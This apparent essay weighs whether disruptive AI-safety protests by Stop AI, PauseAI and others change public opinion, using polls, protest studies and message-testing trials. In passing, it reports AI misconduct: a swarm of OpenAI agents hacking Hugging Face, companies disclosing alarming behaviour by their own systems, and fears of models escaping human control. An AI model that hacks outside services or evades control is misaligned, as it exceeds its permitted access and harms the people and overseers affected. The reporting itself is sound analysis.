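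The issue had reached national politics by the autumn. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech account of Washington Post reporting, says data centres had become important in races including those for governor of Ohio and for the Senate in Ohio and Michigan. Some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from President Trump's support for data centres. No blockade of an AI company has had a comparable effect on candidates.

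These campaigns have advantages that Stop AI lacks. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, people who opposed a local data centre mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). Residents would bear all three themselves, and a local official can refuse the project. People who fear that a future model will escape human control have no visible local harm to point to and no council that can vote on the matter.

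Lawful opposition to data centres has not prevented violence either. Early in April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Neither the shooting nor the attack on Altman visibly reduced public opposition to data centres. In the March poll, 65% opposed a local project, compared with 72% in an October poll by a different firm. The two firms worded their questions differently, so the 7-point gap may not be a real increase.

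A campaign against a data centre can also win without advancing AI safety, because the company may move the rejected project to another state and train its AI model there.

### What the polls show

By October 2026, most Americans had come to think AI was developing too fast. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of adults held this view, while 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought the pace was too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

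In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults conducted from 9 to 13 October, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 66% opposed building new data centres in the United States. People were evenly divided on whether AI was good or bad for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

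Neither result on its own shows change over time, which pollsters can measure only by repeating a question. The table collects repeated questions from Birnbaum's account of the Quinnipiac poll, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, and a Bentley University and Gallup survey reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Three of the earlier figures come from subtracting the reported increase from the later figure. Birnbaum gives the Quinnipiac increases as percentages, and the table treats them as percentage points.

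| Poll | Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI is likely to reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Fox News | Extremely or very worried about AI | 56% (late 2023) | 63% (December 2025) |
| Bentley-Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | Nearly 40% (2026) |

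The increases in the Quinnipiac and Fox polls are too large to be sampling noise. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the difference between two similar polls has a margin of between 4 and 5 points. The levels in different rows are not comparable. Quinnipiac and Gallup both asked about harm and good, but their results in the same year were more than 15 points apart, probably because they worded the question differently.

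In these polls, more people supported slowing AI than stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that most people wanted AI development to slow down and very few wanted it to stop completely. Most thought the United States had to develop AI to compete, and to do so faster than China. A conditional pause like the one Trazzi demands is compatible with this view because it would also bind rivals. The permanent ban on AGI that Stop AI wants is harder to reconcile with it, although people who reject a halt to all AI might still accept a ban on the most powerful kind.

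Fewer people worry about extinction than about other dangers from AI. In the ABC poll, 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% of it causing human extinction. A third is still a remarkable share, but the gap may help explain why protest groups have widened their message.

### Why protest cannot take the credit

Public support for slowing AI predates the disruptive protests. In July 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. PauseAI was then two months old and Stop AI did not yet exist. The institute may have chosen wording that favoured its position, but even a generous allowance for that leaves a majority, which blockades could not have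 created.

The later increase in worry also doesn't match the timing of the protests well. Quinnipiac finished its interviews in mid-March 2026, before the first big San Francisco march and the attack on Altman's home. Hunger strikes, a lockdown and a process server handing Altman a subpoena on stage did make the news between April 2025 and those interviews. But Bentley and Gallup found that attitudes had been improving for two years before they worsened, and Stop AI was already blocking doors during part of those two years.

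During the same months, companies also reported alarming behaviour by their own systems, and OpenAI had just disclosed six such cases when protesters marched in September 2026. More than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies signed a letter warning that capabilities could outrun their ability to control them. By October, the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Warnings from people who build and profit from the technology probably persuade more of the public than protests outside their offices.

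Jobs and data centres were also changing public opinion of AI. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways, while age and party made little difference. Fear of job losses rose 14 points in under a year, more than any other attitude in the table. Data centres made AI a local issue in towns where nobody had seen a protest against OpenAI.

It would also be surprising if protests of a few hundred people had caused most of an 11-point shift, since even the much larger Women's Marches did not consistently change political attitudes. The protests may have contributed through press coverage, but the polls cannot separate that contribution from the effects of the layoffs and the executives' warnings, because news of all three reached every part of the country.

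The polls also cannot show that disruption did no harm. Support for regulation was high in October, six months after the firebomb, which rules out a collapse. But if the attack or the blockades had lowered support by 2 or 3 points while other events raised it by 10, support would still have risen.

People's opinion of AI can also differ from their opinion of those protesting against it. The ABC poll found that 57% think AI is bad for society. It covered AI's risks and benefits, regulation, Trump, the parties and data centres, but its published results include nothing on protesters, so they don't show what respondents think of Kaufmyn or whether they have heard of her. Most Britons disliked Just Stop Oil but still cared about the climate, so high concern about AI is not good evidence of what people think of Stop AI.

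Pollsters could measure this by surveying the same people before and after a planned protest, as Social Change Lab did around the M25 blockade, with questions about Stop AI, PauseAI and AI policy. The questionnaire should also include an invented organisation, to show how many respondents claim to know groups they have never heard of. Such claims would probably be at least as common as in the M25 study, because the AI groups are less well known and have confusingly similar names.

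## Whether findings from other movements apply to AI protest

Nobody has measured how a blockade of an AI company affects support for PauseAI or for AI regulation. Advocates deciding whether to padlock OpenAI's doors have to reason from motorway blockades, disrupted horse races and lunch counter sit-ins, and they reach opposite conclusions. Part of their disagreement is about checkable facts, such as how many people already want a pause and who has the power to order one.

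### The dispute among AI safety advocates

People who want a radical flank usually begin by arguing that dangerous AI systems could arrive within a few years, so ordinary campaigning may be too slow. They also argue that the industry can outspend any charity that lobbies against it. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Michaël Trazzi turned to a hunger strike after a small, brief PauseAI protest frustrated him. He told Transformer that activists put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". Guido Reichstadter brought similar views to Stop AI from campaigns on climate change and abortion. According to Morgan, he had already fasted for two weeks outside a Miami mayor's offices and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington.

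Some defenders of disruption also make a moral argument. Holdo (2026) writes in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* that Wynd Kaufmyn, the retired teacher jailed over the OpenAI blockade, did what many people think every citizen should do. He quotes MIT professor Max Tegmark, who complained that she was going to jail while executives who say their products may cause human extinction were not. That comparison may win sympathy, because a 69-year-old in handcuffs is hard to portray as a menace. But someone can accept the comparison and still doubt that the blockade changed anyone's mind about AI.

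Anton Leicht, a researcher and commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would risk linking reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he thinks the field's strongest assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. Expert advocates working inside governments influenced President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the British institute that tests new models, and the European Union's AI Act. Advocates who depend on access to officials have little to gain from a blockade and could lose influence.

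Leicht's objection also applies to lawful mass movements. He expects a broad campaign to take up whatever draws a crowd, such as a halt to data centres, and eventually to drop the issue of extinction risk. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, acted on a related fear when it parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.

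Much of what the insiders won did not last, which weakens their case. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's order, and the EU has postponed several duties under its AI Act. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the result. Quiet persuasion can still win public endorsements, though these are not laws. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to back safety measures in public.

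PauseAI agrees with Stop AI that insiders are not enough, and with Leicht that lawbreakers could damage the cause. Felix De Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause is already "broadly popular" and that his group's job is to turn that popularity into action. Lawful protest lets cautious people take part and gives opponents less to use against the movement. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, is encouraged by the British campaign against the slave trade, which won over the public quickly. But the campaign took 20 years to get the trade banned, from the founding of the main abolitionist committee in 1787 to the ban in 1807, which is too long for anyone who expects superhuman AI this decade.

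Recruitment provides some support for PauseAI's lawful approach. Its weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after news that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. The news apparently drove these gains, rather than anything PauseAI did, but they show that a lawful group can grow quickly without obvious help from a radical flank.

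### Whether the public can tell the groups apart

Contrast with a radical group can help a moderate one only if people know of both groups and see a difference between them. In the M25 study, half the public already supported Friends of the Earth before Just Stop Oil's activists climbed the gantries. PauseAI is about three years old, and people could easily confuse it with Stop AI or Stop the AI Race. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for people who make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that outside Silicon Valley and Washington the usual response to the field is "Who are you guys?"

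The groups also appear in public together. PauseAI organised the London march of February 2026 jointly with Pull the Plug, whose co-founder Frieda Lurken had earlier helped to found Extinction Rebellion, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* About 300 people attended at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. That autumn, Pull the Plug activists walked into a London dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking and shouted slogans until people wrestled them out. Pull the Plug advocates direct action and PauseAI does not, but someone who saw them march together could reasonably think of them as one movement. Such alliances bring PauseAI more people but make it look less distinct from groups like Pull the Plug, and it probably can't avoid that trade-off.

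Smaller audiences know the groups much better. A congressional aide who handles AI policy, or an engineer who walks past the pickets every week, can probably tell Holly Elmore's lawful organisation from the people who chained the door. For them, the contrast could make the moderates look more reasonable. Haines's definition of radicalism allows for this because it depends on the audiences that matter to the movement. But well-informed people can also ask a moderate group to answer for the radicals, as reporters did with Elmore after the attack on Sam Altman's home.

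Stop AI's blockades will probably have little effect, good or bad, on national opinion of PauseAI while few people have heard of either group. An act of violence is the most likely exception, because it would reach people who have never heard of any of these organisations and give them their first impression of all of them.

### Whether a majority already agrees

Scholars of protest think that how well disruption works depends heavily on what the public already believes. *Social Change and Protests* (2023), a survey that Apollo Academic Surveys designed with Social Change Lab, collected the views of 120 academics, most of whom study sociology or political science. One question asked how effective disruptive protest might be for different kinds of issue, where effectiveness covered every outcome from public awareness to policy.

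| Awareness of the issue | Support for the cause | Example | Scholars who thought disruption could be effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Climate change | 69% |
| Low | Low | Animal advocacy | 48% |
| High | Low | Opposition to vaccination | 30% |

The animal advocacy figure comes from Social Change Lab's *An expert survey on social movements and protest*, which also found that 42% of respondents thought disruption would be at least somewhat ineffective for that cause. The order of the rows makes sense because a blockade can introduce people to an issue they have never thought about, and some may end up agreeing. But for people who already know the issue and reject the cause, more attention is another reason to be annoyed.

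AI's place in this table depends on what protesters demand. In a September 2026 Opinium poll, 69% of British adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less, a majority similar to the one for climate action. On the most powerful systems, 37% wanted a pause until stronger safeguards were in place, and 18% wanted development to stop altogether, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. If those were alternative answers to one question, a narrow majority of 55% wanted at least a pause. The permanent ban that Stop AI demands looks closer to the bottom row. The poll is therefore more encouraging for a group that blocks doors to demand regulation than for Stop AI, which has been blocking doors.

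The 69% figure needs some caution. Social Change Lab wrote to about 100 academics whose papers it admired or who edited leading journals. Just over half replied, and the researchers asked them to pass the survey on to two or three colleagues. People recruited in this way may share assumptions, and those who have spent their careers studying protest may be inclined to think it matters. The scholars' answers are also hard to reconcile, because 45% agreed that disruptive climate protests cause a backfire, which the question defined as an overall negative consequence. Social Change Lab suggests that they had different tactics in mind for the two questions. The answers are informed judgements rather than measurements, and the survey did not ask about AI.

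Colin Davis, a University of Bristol researcher who took part in the survey, wrote that where a majority already agrees, the important goal is to draw attention to the mismatch between public opinion and policy. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a post from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but do not yet consider the issue extremely important.

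The best argument for disruptive AI protest that other movements provide is that it could raise the issue's salience, since this is the effect disruptive protest has produced most reliably. But AI needed protesters less than home insulation did to become prominent. Its salience rose more than that of any other issue among American voters in 2025, according to LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026). That was before the Hugging Face attack and the executives' calls for a slower pace. An issue can rise fastest and still rank low, so AI's salience may have plenty of room to grow. Yet a blockade by four people adds very little when front pages already carry warnings from inside the companies.

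### Which harms move people to act

People can pay more attention to AI without paying more attention to the risk of losing control of it. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults to test which of AI's harms make people willing to act. It compared 11 arguments about harms including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives some of the arguments' scores on an index of willingness to act.

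| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The extinction argument came last of all 11. The scores are points on an index rather than percentages of people, so the environmental argument did not necessarily persuade seven times as many readers as the extinction argument. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But that figure covers everyone in the trial, so it can't be used to work out how many signed after reading about extinction.

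The middle of the ranking is less certain than the top and bottom. If each participant read one argument, about 315 people read each. With groups of that size, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 7 percentage points between two arguments on an outcome like the petition, so harms ranked next to each other could easily switch places in a second trial.

Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), which includes Social Change Lab's account of the trial, says that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. The researchers randomised the arguments but not the emotions, so people already inclined to act may have been angrier. The result still fits the fact that a data centre has an owner to be angry with and a council that can refuse it, while a future superintelligence has neither.

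Social Change Lab has interests in this subject. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects, promised consulting support to at least two AI advocacy organisations. The proposal also lists Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's donors, and by July 2026 that fund had moved more than a third of the year's grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. A finding that environmental harm mobilises best suits such a funder. Preregistration limits how far these interests could have affected the analysis, and a separate team also found extinction the weakest argument. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised them least. Their strongest themes were jobs and children, whereas Social Change Lab's was environmental harm.

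Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction is a poor rallying cry. People avoid thinking about their own deaths. They find exponential change hard to imagine, so a warning that AI could escape control within months sounds implausible. And a story in which everybody dies has nobody to rescue and no role for the listener.

These findings are a problem for Stop AI, whose original banners carried the least mobilising of the 11 messages. The problem is smaller than it looks, because the trial measured the average response of British adults, while a protest group needs only a few hundred unusually committed people. Coxon's warning about extinction coincided with the largest rise in PauseAI's sign-ups. The trial also took place before the summer's incidents, which made loss of control easier to picture. Repeating it now would show whether the extinction message still comes last.

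The obvious remedy is to lead with jobs or water and bring in extinction later, but Leicht fears that a campaign about immediate harms will crowd out the risk of extinction. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 British and American participants tested the opposite worry, that talk of extinction is a distraction, and found that reading about existential risk did not reduce concern about AI's immediate harms. Nobody seems to have tested Leicht's worry, although it matters more for a movement that has already begun to broaden its message.

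### Whether AI is still less partisan than climate change

If supporters and opponents of AI regulation divide by party, a protest that raises the issue's prominence will mobilise both sides, and a president from the hostile party can safely ignore the protest. Opinion on AI had not divided this way in early 2026. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. They found limited knowledge of AI and widespread pessimism about its effect on jobs. People who know little about an issue are easier to influence, so a first encounter with protesters could shift opinion more than it did for climate change, either towards the protesters' cause or against it.

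Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* describes an 11-country survey from spring 2024 that found majority support for an independent regulator in every country. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but whether AI would destroy or create jobs affected opinion across the political spectrum. In a Gallup survey in the United States, Republicans, Democrats and independents all opposed data centres near their homes. But in an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast.

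Protesters could widen that gap. The Sunrise Movement, which took part in the August occupation in Washington, has strong ties to the American left, and a Republican who sees it in the news may conclude that slowing AI is a left-wing cause. De Simone told Transformer that AI safety must avoid the polarisation of American climate politics "at all costs". But some in Trump's movement are promoting a populist agenda on AI, so the parties could end up competing to look tough on AI companies, which would reduce the risk of left-wing protesters polarising the issue.

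### Who could grant a pause

Executives at a blockaded AI company cannot grant the protesters' demands, at least not alone. Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for stronger safeguards in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed deliberately pacing the development of the most advanced AI. Trump rejected new guardrails as a constraint that would benefit China, and Chinese officials described the proposal as an American attempt to contain their country. Executives who ask for coordination may be sincere or may find it convenient to ask for something they don't expect to get, but either way they can tell protesters that they would slow down if everyone else did. Trazzi's demand for a conditional pledge is therefore easier to win than Stop AI's demand, but a pledge that takes effect only when every rival signs would not slow anyone until then.

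According to 80,000 Hours, the US government could easily stop the race to superintelligence if that were its top priority. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and the machines they need come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. The government plausibly has that power, but if it made AI its top priority, it might decide to win the race instead. Most Americans in the CBS News poll wanted their country to develop AI faster than China. Making AI a more prominent issue would help stop the race only if voters connect it with slowing down.

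Public pressure can also produce bad laws. LabourList warns that it mostly makes politicians chase the public mood. The LessWrong post proposes that the public make the issue impossible to ignore while experts write the rules. That would require the experts to stay on good terms with the movement, and Leicht doubts they can do so without losing credibility.

Employees are the remaining audience, and a blockade affects them most directly. Google's staff helped end its work on Project Maven, so a company's engineers can have more influence over it than a large number of outsiders. Someone who has to climb over a protester, or who sat through the OpenAI lockdown, may become less willing to listen to colleagues who share the protesters' worries. Others may feel uncomfortable enough to speak up. No one has published a survey of these employees' reactions, although a questionnaire before and after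 a planned protest would cost little.

Disruption has worked better where the decision-maker was local and could refuse. In Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people, residents, farmers and Extinction Rebellion opposed Meta's planned data centre. They ran a petition, and 20 activists occupied the council building's public hall days before the vote in December 2021. The council approved the project anyway. Local elections then gave an anti-data-centre party control of the council, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed, and the company gave up in July 2022. The election and the Senate probably mattered much more than the occupation, although Waging Nonviolence presents the outcome as a victory for the whole campaign. A campaign for an AI pause has no comparable piece of land whose sale could be blocked.

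A laboratory is a better target for AI protesters than a motorway. The scholars in the 2023 survey agreed that protests are more likely to do good when they directly target the institutions causing the harm, and 90% thought nonviolent climate protests aimed at governments were at least somewhat effective. At the webinar *Do disruptive protests work?*, Kylie Fuller and Robb Willer presented research on protests by Animal Rising and Just Stop Oil, along with two British experiments. They found that disruptive actions with little connection to their cause reduced support for the protest group but often won more coverage and donations. Padlocking OpenAI's door has an obvious connection to AI, so it should annoy the public less than blocking a road, but it may also attract fewer reporters and donors.

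Even a successful protest would probably change the chance of a pause very little. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause requires the public to rank AI risk among its top concerns, a president willing to act, and cooperation from China, and that each has a 30% chance once the previous ones are in place. The chance of a pause is then 2.7%. A disruptive campaign that raised the chance of public concern to 33% would raise the chance of a pause to just under 3%. If the campaign also made the issue more partisan and cut the chance of a willing president to 27%, that gain would disappear. Someone who believes that human survival is at stake may think a gain of 0.3 points is well worth a week in jail. But a poll showing that a protest added a point to an existing majority for regulation would be very weak evidence that a pause had become more likely.

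### The likely effects of each tactic

The table gives the likely direction of each effect among people who hear about the protest. Most people have not heard of any of the AI protests so far, so the effect on national opinion is probably close to zero for every tactic except violence.

Experiments and real cases give different results on whether violence by one group helps a movement's peaceful groups. In experiments by Simpson and colleagues and by Dasch and colleagues, peaceful groups benefited from the contrast with a violent one, and participants had a clear description of each. After the firebombing of Altman's home, readers had no such description to set against commentators who portrayed the whole movement as extremist. Transformer reported that some social media users cheered the attacker, but people who post such reactions are a poor sample of the public.

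The evidence is weakest for hunger strikes, because none of the experiments discussed so far included one. They probably provoke little backlash, since they don't disrupt other people's daily lives.

| Tactic | Moderate groups | Salience | Support for policy | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful march | Small gain in recruits | Small rise that fades within months | No change, or a very small rise | Gethin and Pons's 14 American protest waves; Brehm and Gruhl's German polling | Moderate that opinion barely moves; low on recruits |
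| Hunger strike | Unknown, probably little effect | Small rise if the press covers it | Unknown, probably no change | Coverage of the 2025 strikes; no experiments | Very low |
| Nonviolent blockade of a laboratory | Small gain where people can tell the groups apart, otherwise none or a small loss | Rise if the press covers it | Between a small loss and a small gain | Simpson and colleagues' experiments and the M25 study for the gain; the large French experiment for the losses; Vandeweerdt for salience and a gain in policy support; Social Change Lab's Just Stop Oil surveys for no change in policy support | Moderate on salience; low on the rest |
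| Violence | Loss, as opponents link them to the attack | Large rise, much of it concerning crime | Loss | Wasow on the 1960s; the 2018 experiment on anti-racist violence; press coverage of the Altman attack; Los Angeles in 1992 as a counterexample | Moderate on policy support; low on moderate groups |
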